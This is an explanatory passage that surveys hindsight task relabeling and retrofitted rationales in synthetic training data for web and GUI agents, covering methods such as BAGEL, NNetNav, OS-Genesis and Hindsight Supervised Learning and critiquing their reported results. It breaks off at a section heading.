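# Hindsight task relabeling and retrofitted rationales in synthetic agent trajectories

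## What are hindsight task relabeling and retrofitted rationales?

Hindsight task relabeling and retrofitted rationales are two ways of making training data for AI agents that operate websites and computer programs. In hindsight relabeling, a model acts first, and then someone (nearly always a second model) writes an instruction that the finished run fulfils. A retrofitted rationale is reasoning that a model writes with the action or its outcome already in its context. The dataset's builders then place this reasoning before the action. Some datasets contain both.

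Suppose a language model is exploring a text editor with no specific task. It opens the File menu, then Edit, then View, where it clicks Soft Wrap, which breaks long lines to fit the window. A second model reads the record and labels it with the task "turn on Soft Wrap". A third fills in the reasoning, inserting "this option is in the View menu" before the click on View. The first model clicked View with no particular goal, when the words "Soft Wrap" were not on the screen, but the training example now appears to show a user who wanted Soft Wrap and knew where it was.

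The editor is invented, but similar procedures are used in practice. *LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which a teacher model acts on simulated screens without a user instruction until it judges that it has finished something coherent. A summarizer describes what the model accomplished and turns the description into an instruction. The teacher then rewrites its own thoughts to fit that instruction. This teacher has more direction than the one in the editor, since it sets itself small goals along the way, such as "Navigate to my account page", but the overall task and the final wording of the thoughts still come after the last click.

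### The parts of a demonstration

In this literature, an agent is a language model that acts in an environment such as a website or desktop. It takes one action at a time, such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Before each action it receives an observation, either a screenshot or a text outline of the buttons, links and fields on the page. Many agents also write a thought before they act, a line or more of reasoning about what to do next. A trajectory is the record of one run, with its observations, actions and any thoughts in order. The instruction is the natural-language task that the training data pair with the trajectory.

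Several models can help create one demonstration. The explorer produces the trajectory before an instruction exists, the labeler writes the instruction, and the annotator writes retrofitted rationales. The student model trains on the result.

Training usually means supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training of a model to reproduce the actions and thoughts in example trajectories. Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, cut each trajectory into one example per step:

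$$(g,\ \tau_{<t},\ o_t)\ \longrightarrow\ (r_t,\ a_t)$$

The student gets the instruction $g$, the trajectory so far $\tau_{<t}$ and the current observation $o_t$, and should produce the thought $r_t$ and the action $a_t$. The format doesn't record when someone wrote $r_t$ or what the writer knew at the time. A student that trains on the Soft Wrap record gets the instruction "turn on Soft Wrap" and a picture of an editor with its menus closed, and learns to answer with the thought "this option is in the View menu" and a click.

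The closed menus matter because the agent sees a screen and not the whole program or site. The technical term is partial observability. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, define the environment accordingly: it has a state $s_t$ that the agent cannot inspect, and the agent must choose its action from the history of what it has seen and done. Wang and colleagues give a concrete version for web pages. If $V_t$ is the part of the page now in view, and every element $e$ has a bounding box, then

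$$o_t = \{\, e \in s_t : \mathrm{bbox}(e) \cap V_t \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

so the agent observes exactly those elements whose boxes overlap the view. A link below the fold is in the state and absent from the observation. The same goes for an item in a menu that nobody has opened yet. Someone who reads the finished record, on the other hand, has seen every menu that the explorer opened.

### What can be written late

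Builders can write three parts of a demonstration late, and they do so in various combinations.

The first is the instruction. The explorer then runs on a generic prompt, which in *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (2025) is "Explore the APP_NAME app exhaustively". Some builders keep the exploratory run and label it. Others, including Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) in *OS-Genesis*, use exploration only to generate instructions and then collect a new run for each.

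Some pipelines also change the actions after the fact. *SynthAgent* (2025) removes "noisy" actions from the finished trajectory. In the editor example, this might well cut the visits to File and Edit, leaving a record in which the agent opens the right menu first. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which concerns agents that call software tools, goes further. A model explores, another step writes a task based on what happened, and a model then performs the task again with a guide extracted from the exploratory run. The training example keeps the second run and leaves out the circumstances of the exploration.

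Rationales are often added after the actions for an innocent reason. *SWE-AGILE* (2026) notes that recordings of people using graphical interfaces often contain actions but no reasoning, so anyone who wants reasoning has to add it. In *Towards Scalable Lightweight GUI Agents via Multi-role Orchestration* (2026), the annotator gets the goal, the earlier actions, the screenshot and the action itself, and is told not to mention any predicted action. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (2026), an agent that examines images and text for signs of forgery, combines retrofitted rationales with steered actions. For hard cases, a guide model that has the correct answer judges each attempted step, and another model then rewrites the reasoning to remove traces of the hints.

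The table sets out who knew what. "Screens so far" means the observations up to the moment of the action.

| Written late | Writer of the instruction knew | Chooser of the actions knew | Writer of the thoughts knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | at most a few pages of the site | the instruction, the screens so far | the instruction, the screens so far |
| Instruction | the whole run | the screens so far | the screens so far |
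| Actions (detours cut) | at most a few pages of the site | the whole run, when cutting | the instruction, the screens so far |
| Thoughts | the task, before the run | the instruction, the screens so far | the next action, sometimes the outcome |
| Instruction and thoughts (the Soft Wrap case) | the whole run | the screens so far | the instruction, the actions, the outcome |
| Instruction and actions (guided replay) | an exploratory run | the instruction, the screens so far, a guide from that run | the same, where there are thoughts |
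| Actions and thoughts | the task, before the run | the screens so far, hints from a holder of the answer | the hints, until a rewrite removes their traces |
| **The student, at test time** | a user supplies the instruction | the instruction, the screens so far | the instruction, the screens so far |

Any cell that includes more than the bottom row describes knowledge the student won't have. In the second row, the explorer had no instruction, so it knew *less* than the student will, and none of its actions relied on inside information. The foreknowledge enters when a labeler pairs the run with a task chosen after seeing the outcome, which makes a lucky click look like an informed one.

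### From robot arms to language

Relabeling is older than language-model agents. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) traces learning about many goals from one run back to Kaelbling's 1993 work. The widely cited version comes from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which dealt with robot arms and reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its own actions rather than from examples.

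"Hindsight Experience Replay" addresses the problem of rare rewards. If a robot arm earns a reward only when it slides a puck onto a target, early training consists almost entirely of failures, and the reward gives the learner little way to tell them apart. The paper compares such a failure to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right. The shot would have gone in if the net had been further to the right, and a learner can use that information. The method therefore stores each run twice, once with its original goal and once with a goal that it did reach.

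To do this they need two things. Every goal $g$ comes with a test $f_g(s)$, which equals 1 if the state $s$ satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. And there must be a function $m$ that returns, for any state, some goal which that state satisfies:

$$f_{m(s)}(s) = 1 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

A run that ends in state $s_T$ counts as a success at the goal $m(s_T)$, whatever goal the arm was originally given. This swap is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them. In a toy problem where the agent must turn one string of $n$ bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, the standard algorithm succeeded only up to 13 bits, but with relabeling it succeeded up to 50.

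For a robot arm, $m$ can simply return the puck's position as the goal. There is no such ready-made function for instructions in ordinary language, where many instructions can correctly describe the same state. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) uses a "teacher" program that reads a game's internal state and describes in words what the agent achieved. If an agent on its way to the armor ends up at a blue torch, it gets the new goal "Go to blue torch", though "Reach the largest blue object" might describe the same state. When the agent sees only part of the scene, the teacher can use the history of the whole episode, not just its end. This is a sensible fix, but it gives the labeler more information than the agent had at any one step.

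Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) had no such teacher in *HIGhER*, so they learned the mapping from the agent's own successes. They found that even when each attribute in a relabeled instruction, such as the colour, had a 50% chance of being wrong, the agent did about 80% as well as one with perfect labels.

Sumers, Marino and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents*, then used a general-purpose model for the labeling. They had a simulated agent lift objects in a room, telling it only to lift something. They then showed the last frame of each run to a model that reads images and text, and asked it what the object was. Only 54.7% of the answers contained the object's usual name. Retraining on these labels raised the rate at which the agent lifted the requested object from 7.1% to 64.4%, compared with 97.9% when it was trained on perfect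 labels. Sumers and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate the relabeled runs instead of using reinforcement learning. Murty and colleagues apply the same combination of a general-purpose labeler and imitation training to web browsing.

In the robot work, the learner treats a relabeled run as evidence about where an action leads and weighs it along with its failures, whereas in SFT the model learns to imitate the run.

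When the method is applied to web data, one run can still fit many correct instructions. The same clicks in the editor fit "turn on Soft Wrap", "stop the text from running off the side of the window", which omits the label a student might look for, and "switch on the wrapping option in the View menu", which reveals the location.

### Why builders work backwards

One reason is that designing tasks by hand takes a lot of work. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark project in which people spent more than 1,800 hours designing about 360 realistic computer tasks. Having a model invent the tasks takes far less human work, but a model that invents them in advance does so without information about the site.

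*Go-Browse* (2025) uses the now-common terms "instruction-first" for methods that write a task and then have an agent attempt it, and "interaction-first" for methods that act and then write the task. Murty and colleagues give examples of how instruction-first methods go wrong. "Delete the first post on r/callofdutyfans" is a plausible request on a forum site, but the agent may be unable to carry it out. A model that has seen only the landing page of a code-hosting site can't write a task about Eric Bailey's contributions to a project there, because it has no information about him. *SynWeaver* (2026) finds a milder form of this problem in tasks that a model proposes from a single page in the middle of a site, which look reasonable there but prove infeasible some clicks later.

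A relabeled instruction avoids this problem because an agent has just carried it out, which makes it "feasible by definition", as Murty and colleagues put it. That holds only if the instruction describes what happened, and it may not. *BAGEL* (2024) acknowledges that an exploratory run may match no reasonable instruction, and *HATS* (2026) reports that labels written in a single pass over a raw run are often vague or inconsistent with the actions. *Go-Browse* points out that explorers without a task can also spend a lot of time on things nobody would want done.

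Even a perfect label guarantees only that a path to the goal exists from where the run began. An agent that started with just the instruction and the first screen might have had no reason to take that path.

### Search and recall

An agent told to "turn on Soft Wrap" can find the right click by search or by recall. Search means choosing actions to find out where something is, and trying something else when a guess fails. Recall means going straight to where similar data showed it to be.

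Recalling where an option is often works better than searching for it. In KDE's text editor, the word wrap option is under View, then Word Wrap, according to KDE's *The View Menu*, and an agent that remembers this doesn't have to search the other menus. People who know a program work this way. Results from Murty and colleagues are at least consistent with such a benefit. They trained one student model on runs from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, and another on runs from live websites. The first solved 16.3% of the WebArena tasks and the second 9.5%, while on a benchmark of live sites the first solved 28.1% and the second 35.2%. Familiarity with the sites helps, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the benefit comes from remembering where things are and how much from other kinds of practice on those sites.

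The same memory misleads where the layout differs, and for this one option it differs a good deal:

- EditPad Pro's *Options|Word Wrap* puts it in the Options menu.
- Microsoft's *Manage word wrap in the editor* sends users of Visual Studio to Tools, then Options, then the text editor settings.
- In the Studio editor that expert.ai describes in *Soft wrap*, the user right-clicks the margin beside the text.

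JetBrains' *Soft-wrap* advises users of its editors to open a command search box and type the command's name, which is close to a pure example of search in an interface.

In KDE's editor, an agent that recalls and an agent that searches might make the same clicks, so their success rates would not distinguish them. In EditPad Pro, both might reasonably try View first. If the item isn't there, the searching agent closes the menu and tries the next one, while the recalling agent clicks whatever looks closest or opens View again. Once someone has cut the visits to File and Edit from the Soft Wrap record, it has no example of an agent opening a menu and not finding the item.

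## How does free exploration become labeled training data?

A raw exploratory run seldom makes a good demonstration, and three methods from 2024 handle this differently. In BAGEL, a model labels the run with a task, an agent attempts that task from the start, and the model labels the new attempt. In NNetNav, a model checks the run every few steps and abandons it if no sensible task describes it so far. OS-Genesis discards the exploratory runs and keeps only task ideas, which a model infers from single clicks.

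The scores below are outdated, since they date from 2024 and mostly come from small models. The comparisons are still useful because each paper changes the data while keeping the agent's underlying model fixed.

### Acting on the label

In *BAGEL*, one language model, Google's PaLM 2, fills every role under different prompts. As explorer, it acts for up to 15 steps without an instruction. As labeler, it writes an instruction for the run, and as filter it decides whether the two match. If they do, the pair goes into the dataset. If they don't, an agent gets the instruction alone, tries to carry it out from the beginning, and the labeler describes what that agent did:

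$$g^{t} \sim p_{\text{label}}(\cdot \mid \tau^{t}), \qquad \tau^{t+1} \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid g^{t})$$

Here $\tau^t$ is the run in round $t$, $g^t$ is its label, and "$\sim$" means the model samples the left side given what follows the bar. The loop stops when the filter accepts a pair, or after five rounds.

Suppose the explorer in the text editor opens View, points at Zoom and then clicks Soft Wrap. The labeler mislabels this as "change the zoom level", and the filter rejects the pair. The agent then attempts that instruction by opening View and clicking Zoom In. The labeler writes "zoom in", and the filter accepts the new pair. This demonstration is correct, but the data no longer includes Soft Wrap. The loop drifts towards tasks that the labeler can describe and the agent can already do (the paper also gives a probability formula for this drift).

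The second attempt removes some of the hindsight. The agent doesn't see the earlier run, so it has to find the right menu from the screens in front of it, as a student would. But the stored instruction is still the label of the last run rather than the instruction the agent was following. In the example, the agent was trying to change the zoom level and happened to zoom in. Pairs that the filter accepts in the first round come from ordinary hindsight relabeling.

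BAGEL's agent learns from these demonstrations without any change to its weights. For each new task, BAGEL retrieves the demonstrations with the most similar instructions and adds them to the agent's prompt. The main test used MiniWoB++, a set of small artificial web pages with one type of task each, such as picking a date or answering an email. On the 10 hardest of 55 tasks, the mean score rose from 46.8 without demonstrations to 61.0 with them. On ToolQA, where an agent answers questions by calling databases and other tools, the score rose by a little over 2 points.

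The loop mattered more than the order of exploration and instruction. The experimenters also ran a version that began with a model's guesses at likely tasks:

| MiniWoB++ mean score | One pass | Up to five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start from an invented instruction | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Start from exploration | 53.0 | 61.0 |

With a single pass, relabeled exploration beat invented instructions by one point, a difference too small to mean much over 500 test episodes. Relabeled exploration showed an advantage only after an agent had acted on the labels.

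Another comparison separates learning how the environment works from learning which actions go with which instruction. When the experimenters shuffled the retrieved demonstrations so that runs appeared under the wrong instructions, the agent still did better than with no demonstrations. Correct pairing added only 0.8 points. So at least some of the benefit came from seeing valid actions, whatever the instruction. A drop in invalid actions, such as typing into a checkbox, from an average of 1.3 to 0.1 on the date-picking task supports this.

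Knowing how a date picker works helps with any date, but other lessons were narrower. Every BAGEL demonstration of booking a flight was for December, while the test asked for dates throughout the year. On a mock search engine, the demonstrations included tasks like going to the third page of results, but the agent failed when asked for the ninth result, which required counting the results on each page to work out where the ninth would be. Some demonstrations also didn't achieve their instructions, and when the experimenters removed these by hand, the MiniWoB++ score rose by another 7 points.

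### Labeling a run while it is under way

Longer tasks on realistic sites pose a harder problem, because the number of possible click sequences grows so fast that most long runs accomplish nothing useful. Murty, Bahdanau and Manning (2024) address this in *NNetscape Navigator*, the first version of the NNetNav paper, by observing that an instruction for a complex task can usually be broken into smaller tasks that can also be named. If nobody can say what a run has achieved after its first few steps, it probably won't become a sensible long task either.

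The explorer gets a short description of a person instead of an instruction, and has to simulate something that person might do on the site. After each action, a model writes a sentence or two about what changed on the page. Every four steps, the labeler reads these summaries and guesses what the user had asked for, and a scorer judges whether the run so far fits the guess. If it doesn't, the run ends. Otherwise, the run and the guess are saved together as a demonstration and the explorer continues, for up to 40 steps on WebArena and 20 on MiniWoB++.

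One run can therefore yield several demonstrations, each containing the one before. The published examples include "Find a kitchen utensil organizer" and "Find a kitchen utensil organizer within a certain budget", which could well be two labels from one run. The checks also reduce wasted exploration. They ended over 60% of WebArena runs after 16 actions and 65% of MiniWoB++ runs after four, mostly because those first actions failed to execute.

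The same checks may remove examples of search. In the Soft Wrap run, the explorer found the item on its fourth click, just in time for the first check. Had the item been in the sixth menu, the labeler would have had only a record of menus being opened and closed. It might have labeled this "look through the menus", and the scorer might have let the run continue. Otherwise, the run would have ended before the explorer found the item. The pruning figures don't show how often that happens, but requiring a nameable achievement every four steps seems likely to favor runs whose early clicks produce a result.

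The explorer's own thoughts don't mention the instruction, so a model then writes new ones from the instruction, the page and the recorded action. A WebArena agent also has to finish with a stop action that contains any answer the user wanted, but the explorer had no question to answer. A model therefore gets the instruction and the last page, is told as a pretext that "we forgot to collect the final stop action", and guesses what the agent would have answered. This is fairly harmless, since a student at that point also has the instruction and the last page.

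### Replacing the explorer's actions

In the first version of NNetNav, the student imitates the explorer's actions. In the revised version, Murty and colleagues keep the pages that the explorer visited but replace each recorded action with one that a model chooses for the new instruction.

In the editor, a model now looks at the closed menus and decides where to click to turn on Soft Wrap. It may choose View or, reasonably, Edit. Either way, the student no longer has to imitate a click that the explorer made for some other reason. If the model chooses using only the screens so far, a student in the same position could have worked out the same action.

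Replacement takes the explorer's luck out of the single action, but the instruction and the sequence of pages still contain hindsight. If the explorer opened File first, the next recorded page shows the File menu, even if the replacement action was a click on Edit. The student is trained on a plausible guess without its result, so it gets no examples of recovering from a bad guess. The pages also still end at the View menu, because the labeler chose the task to fit where the run ended.

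### Did the instructions help, or the runs?

NNetNav data differs from instruction-first data in two ways. Its instructions come from real runs, and each stays paired with the run it describes. To separate the effects of these differences, Murty and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on three datasets produced by GPT-4o-mini. The first was instruction-first, the second came from NNetNav, and the third kept NNetNav's instructions but had GPT-4o-mini carry out each one in a new run.

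| Training data | MiniWoB++ (mean reward) | WebArena (tasks solved) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Instruction-first | 0.28 | 4.2% |
| NNetNav | 0.48 | 7.2% |
| NNetNav instructions, fresh runs | 0.36 | 6.0% |

At face value, better instructions improve on the instruction-first data, and the hindsight runs add a further gain. Murty and colleagues take the last two rows as evidence that hindsight helps.

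The evidence for that last step is weak. WebArena has 812 tasks, but the site-by-site percentages fit a test of about 100. For example, 3.8% is one task in 26, and 4.5% is one in 22. If so, the four rows represent one, four, seven and six solved tasks, and the hindsight runs beat the fresh ones by one task. Even over all 812 tasks, a gap of 1.2 points could be due to chance.

The MiniWoB++ test covered eight tasks with 20 trials each. The fresh-run student's published average is 0.36, but its published task scores average 0.46, so either the average or one of the task scores must be wrong. If the task scores are right, the advantage of hindsight runs shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.02.

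The advantage over instruction-first data is more solid, though about 60% of it on MiniWoB++ comes from a single task, logging in, where the NNetNav student scored 1.0 and the instruction-first student scored 0.0. The amount of data also differed, because Murty and colleagues equalized the number of runs, not the number of training examples. On WebArena, the NNetNav student had 9,737 examples and the instruction-first student had 1,681, which could explain much of the NNetNav student's lead. On MiniWoB++, the NNetNav student did better with only 2,288 examples against 8,559, so the amount of data can't fully explain the advantage.

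GPT-4o also graded the WebArena attempts from 1 to 5, which gives partial credit. The instruction-first student averaged 1.28, the fresh-run student 1.87 and the NNetNav student 2.05. The order is the same as before, and most of the improvement again comes from the instructions. All three averages are low, since a 1 or 2 under the grading guidelines means a run had major errors or made hardly any progress.

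If hindsight runs do help, the most likely reason is that they match their instructions better than fresh runs do. When GPT-4o graded the training data, the NNetNav demonstrations averaged 3.52 and the fresh runs 2.44. In the fresh runs, GPT-4o-mini often failed at the tasks it was given, so a student trained on them learns to imitate failures. A relabeled run fits because the labeler wrote the instruction to match it, and the NNetNav pairs had already passed a scorer. The paper mentions no such check for the fresh runs, so a fairer comparison would keep only the successful ones.

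That would still not show what the student learns from a hindsight run. Murty and colleagues tested both students on the sites and page types that had supplied their training data, where a student can score as well by recalling what it saw in training as by searching.

### New sites, loops and detours

In the revised version of their paper, Murty and colleagues train Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 demonstrations that the same model generated. In tests on unfamiliar sites, the trained model solves over 16% of tasks on WebArena and 35% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites. These scores are 15 and 31 percentage points higher than before training.

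In the earlier comparison, measured from these baselines, the student trained only on live sites made over half of the WebArena student's gain on WebArena, without any practice on its sites. On live sites, the WebArena student made more than three-quarters of the live-site student's gain.

Search doesn't explain all of this. Untrained models can fail for trivial reasons. Sun and colleagues found that two other small models could hardly produce correctly formatted output on WebArena before training. Learning to write a valid click helps on every site. WebArena also consists of familiar kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and a map, and what an agent remembers from one shop will often be true of another.

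The first version of the paper has a smaller transfer test, which is best set aside because its site scores look like a copying error. Murty and colleagues trained a model on three WebArena sites, graded it on the other two, and reported a gain of 0.06 on the five-point scale. But the site scores for this test are identical to those given elsewhere in the paper for the instruction-first student.

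The revised version's error analysis is more informative about how the agents search. The trained agents are good at operating page elements, but they get stuck in loops and take redundant steps. An agent that opens the same menu twice has either failed to retain what the menu showed or has not learned what else to try. Both are consistent with training on many correct clicks and few failed guesses, although loops are also common in small models.

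The input format may contribute. In the first version, a WebArena student receives the current page and a list of its earlier actions, but none of the earlier pages. On MiniWoB++ it receives only its last action. Searching requires keeping track of the places already ruled out, which a student can hardly do with so little history, however good the demonstrations are.

### From single clicks to tasks

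OS-Genesis avoids labeling long runs. Sun and colleagues start with a program that works through the buttons, links and fields of an app or website by fixed rules, and call GPT-4o only when a text field needs something typed into it. For each action they store a triplet,

$$\langle s_{\text{pre}},\ a,\ s_{\text{post}} \rangle$$

which consists of the screen before the action, the action itself and the screen after it.

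GPT-4o turns each triplet into a small task. If a click opened a dropdown menu, the task might be "click the dropdown to display options". The model then generates a larger task that could include this step, such as "configure application settings". GPT-4o carries out the larger task from the beginning, and the resulting run becomes the demonstration.

The labeler has the result of only one click, but that includes the dropdown and its contents, so it can write about features that aren't visible on the opening screen. The agent that carries out the task has only the instruction and the screens so far, and its false starts can stay in the record. In exchange, OS-Genesis gives up the guarantee that the task can be done, which relabeling a whole run provides. GPT-4o proposes the larger task before anyone has carried it out, so the task may be vague or impossible, and *SynthAgent* criticizes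 the labels on such grounds.

Since some attempts will fail, another GPT-4o prompt scores each run from 1 to 5, based on the steps and the last three screens. Sun and colleagues don't throw away the weak runs, because an incomplete attempt can still contain useful steps. They sample run $g_i$, with score $R_i$, in proportion to its score:

$$P(g_i) = \frac{R_i}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k}$$

The student therefore sees a run with a score of 5 five times as often as one with a score of 1. One of the two criteria is coherence, which includes avoiding "redundant or irrelevant steps". A run in which the agent opens two wrong menus before the right one may lose points, in which case it stays in the training data but the student sees it less often than it would a more direct run.

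Sun and colleagues compared this with an instruction-first method, in which GPT-4o wrote new tasks from the opening screens and some sample tasks, then carried them out. The two datasets had 1,000 runs each, and a third, also instruction-first, had 1,500. They tested on AndroidWorld, which runs phone apps in an emulator, and on WebArena. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by two models that read screenshots.

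| Training data | AndroidWorld, InternVL2-8B | AndroidWorld, Qwen2-VL-7B | WebArena, InternVL2-8B | WebArena, Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.23 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 7.47 |
| Instruction-first | 4.46 | 6.25 | 4.56 | 7.05 |
| Instruction-first, larger set | 5.36 | 9.82 | 7.05 | 5.39 |
| OS-Genesis | 16.96 | 17.41 | 9.96 | 10.79 |

Both models improve greatly on AndroidWorld and modestly on WebArena. The WebArena percentages again fit a test of about 240 tasks, much smaller than the full benchmark. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the lead over the smaller instruction-first set would then be nine tasks. GPT-4o without further training reached 23.70% on AndroidWorld and 16.25% on WebArena, so the trained models still scored below the model that generated their data.

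This comparison is cleaner than NNetNav's in one respect, because GPT-4o wrote the tasks in both cases and then carried them out. It supports the claim that exploration leads to better tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the gain to app functions that the instruction-first method overlooked. The comparison can't show whether training on relabeled exploratory runs helps, because OS-Genesis doesn't do that.

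OS-Genesis also tested the students on AndroidControl, which covers 833 apps, only 20 of which had appeared during data creation. When the agent had to plan its own steps, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 44.54% with OS-Genesis data and 38.84% with the smaller instruction-first set, so the benefit extends to unfamiliar apps. However, AndroidControl also scores whether the agent's type of action matches a reference answer, which gives little credit for sensible detours.

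Performance improved with more runs, then leveled off. Sun and colleagues suggest this was because of the limits of the student models and GPT-4o's limited ability to turn the larger tasks into complete runs. Relabeling avoids the second limit in principle, since an explorer can do something by chance that it couldn't have done on request.

Later projects have used both approaches. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training For Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues start with instructions and aim for breadth. A model writes tasks for 150,000 websites, agents attempt them, and another model judges the results. Pahuja, Lu and colleagues built the web data for *Explorer* (2025) through exploration. They wrote early that year that open agents had improved on recorded tests but still performed well below people on live sites, which they blamed on a lack of large, varied sets of trajectories.

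Human demonstrations are not obviously a good model of search either. Sun and colleagues found that student models trained on OS-Genesis data reached more than 80% of the average success rate of those trained on 1,000 human runs. The human data had varied instructions but surprisingly similar sequences of actions. Sun and colleagues attribute this to people relying on familiar actions, as one would expect from people who already know where things are.

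## Can an agent's failed runs be relabeled as successes?

An agent told to "show line numbers" opens the File, Edit and View menus, clicks Soft Wrap by mistake and stops. The run failed at that task, but it would count as a success if the task were "turn on Soft Wrap". Weak agents produce many such runs, and builders usually throw them away.

Relabeling can recover these runs, much as it does after free exploration, but this agent had a goal from the start. It opened File and Edit to look for something, so a failed run can contain real search, although for a different item than the one in the new label. Whether the student learns anything from those two clicks depends on how the builders treat them.

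### Hindsight Supervised Learning

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), a method that relabels an agent's runs while the agent is still training. The agent, a model with about 1 billion parameters, first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts tasks from the training set. After each attempt, a 70-billion-parameter labeler reads the whole record and lists every goal the agent reached. Each goal becomes a separate demonstration that ends at the step where the agent reached it, so a run with an empty list produces no demonstrations. Successful runs are relabeled too, since an agent may reach other goals on the way to its assigned one.

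The labeler then goes through each demonstration and marks every action as relevant to the new goal ($z_t = 1$) or irrelevant ($z_t = 0$). The training loss ignores the irrelevant ones:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t \,\log P_\theta(a_t \mid \tau_{<t},\, o_t,\, g')$$

Here $g'$ is the new instruction, $T$ is the number of actions, and $P_\theta$ is the agent's probability for the recorded action $a_t$. This is called masking. Masking leaves the run unchanged, so a masked action still appears in the history $\tau_{<t}$ that the agent reads before choosing its next action.

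Some goals are easy to reach by accident and would crowd out the rest. Li and colleagues therefore sample each demonstration in proportion to a weight,

$$w = \left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant actions and $\alpha$ is 0.8. The factor $n$ favors longer tasks, and the ratio $n/T$ favors direct runs. If an agent opens File, Edit and View and then clicks Soft Wrap, and the labeler marks only the last two actions as relevant, the run gets a weight of 1.15. A run that goes straight to View gets a weight of 2.

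The agent makes 18 new attempts after every update. Training uses the 100 most recent relabeled demonstrations along with the ordinary ones, which get 70% of the weight in the loss.

### What the bound says

Li and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap between the agent and an expert. The gap is the average difference between their action probabilities in the situations that the agent gets into. The bound adds up three quantities:

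- how much the agent differs from the expert on the expert's demonstrations
- how much the agent differs from a "hindsight expert" on the relabeled demonstrations, where the hindsight expert stands for the agent's own choices in the cases where it then reached the goal
- how much the hindsight expert differs from the real one.

The last two quantities are multiplied by $2(T-1)$, where $T$ is now the maximum length of a run. The middle one is also multiplied by a coverage ratio, which is large if the expert often visits situations that the hindsight expert rarely visits. Training on both kinds of demonstration reduces the first two quantities. Masking should bring the hindsight expert closer to the real one, and reweighting should improve coverage.

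This bound is a weak guarantee. The gap can't exceed 1, and with the 40-step limit in the household tasks below, the multiplier is 78, so the bound is uninformative once the two experts differ by more than about 1.3% on average. It also assumes that the hindsight expert covers every combination of situation and instruction the real expert would meet. The proof drops a constant of 0.25, which is large for a quantity that can't exceed 1. Taken literally, the definition of the hindsight expert covers only the action that completes a goal, but the agent also trains on the earlier actions. The bound is best treated as motivation for masking and reweighting, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

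### Household tasks, crafting and shopping

Li and colleagues tested HSL on three benchmarks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of a house, the agent must find an object, sometimes clean, heat or cool it, and put it somewhere. In PlanCraft, the agent makes items from Minecraft recipes, and in WebShop, it buys a product that fits a description. Li and colleagues added HSL to SFT and to direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trains the agent to prefer demonstrations to its own failed attempts. They also fine-tuned the agent on relabeled runs generated in advance with BAGEL's method.

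| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms (%) | ALFWorld, new rooms (%) | PlanCraft (%) | WebShop (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.0 | 62.6 |
| SFT with BAGEL data | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.2 | 63.5 |
| SFT with HSL | 93.6 | 96.3 | 75.1 | 66.5 |
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 69.3 |
| DPO with HSL | 92.9 | 95.3 | 75.4 | 70.3 |

The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over three training runs, and the PlanCraft figures come from one. Relabeling helps most on ALFWorld, probably because an agent in a house can accidentally complete many tasks that could serve as goals. A WebShop run ends with one purchase and so yields at most one new goal.

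The gain doesn't come from copying a stronger agent, since the 70-billion-parameter labeler solved only 34% of ALFWorld tasks in familiar rooms and 21% in new ones when it had to do them itself. Recognizing what an agent has done is evidently much easier than doing it, as 180 of the 200 labels that Li and colleagues checked by hand were correct.

The labeler's prompt helped it by listing the six types of task in ALFWorld. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended environment offers no such list. The agent also has to reach a goal by chance before its run can be relabeled. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled demonstrations, and an agent trained with 800 ordinary demonstrations succeeded at it only 55% of the time. The same agent always succeeded at putting a single object somewhere, the most common relabeled goal.

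Li and colleagues claim that HSL beats the alternatives with less than a quarter of the demonstrations. This is true on ALFWorld, where SFT with HSL solved 85.0% of tasks in familiar rooms and 83.6% in new ones using 800 demonstrations, while SFT alone solved 82.1% and 78.4% using the full set of more than 3,200. The claim doesn't hold on WebShop, where DPO with HSL scored 65.5 using 1,000 demonstrations and DPO alone scored 69.5 using the full set of more than 1,800. HSL also saves only demonstrations. The agent needs a steady supply of new runs, and labeling them took more than 60% of the time for each training step.

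The next table shows results in new rooms when Li and colleagues removed parts of the method. The figures appear to come from single training runs.

| Training (ALFWorld, new rooms) | 800 demonstrations (%) | Full set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 55.2 | 78.4 |
| SFT with HSL | 83.6 | 97.8 |
| HSL without reweighting | 80.0 | 93.3 |
| HSL without masking | 58.2 | 90.3 |
| HSL on failed runs only, final goal only | 67.9 | 70.2 |

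The setup in the bottom row is the closest to relabeling failures as successes, and its results are mixed. With few demonstrations, relabeled failures helped a good deal. With the full set, the agent did worse than without any relabeling. Li and colleagues explain that a better agent fails less often, leaving fewer runs to relabel, but that would only explain why relabeling didn't help, not why it hurt. Perhaps the few remaining failures were odd enough to mislead the agent. In any case, much of HSL's benefit comes from other goals the agent reached along the way, including in successful runs.

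### What masking removes

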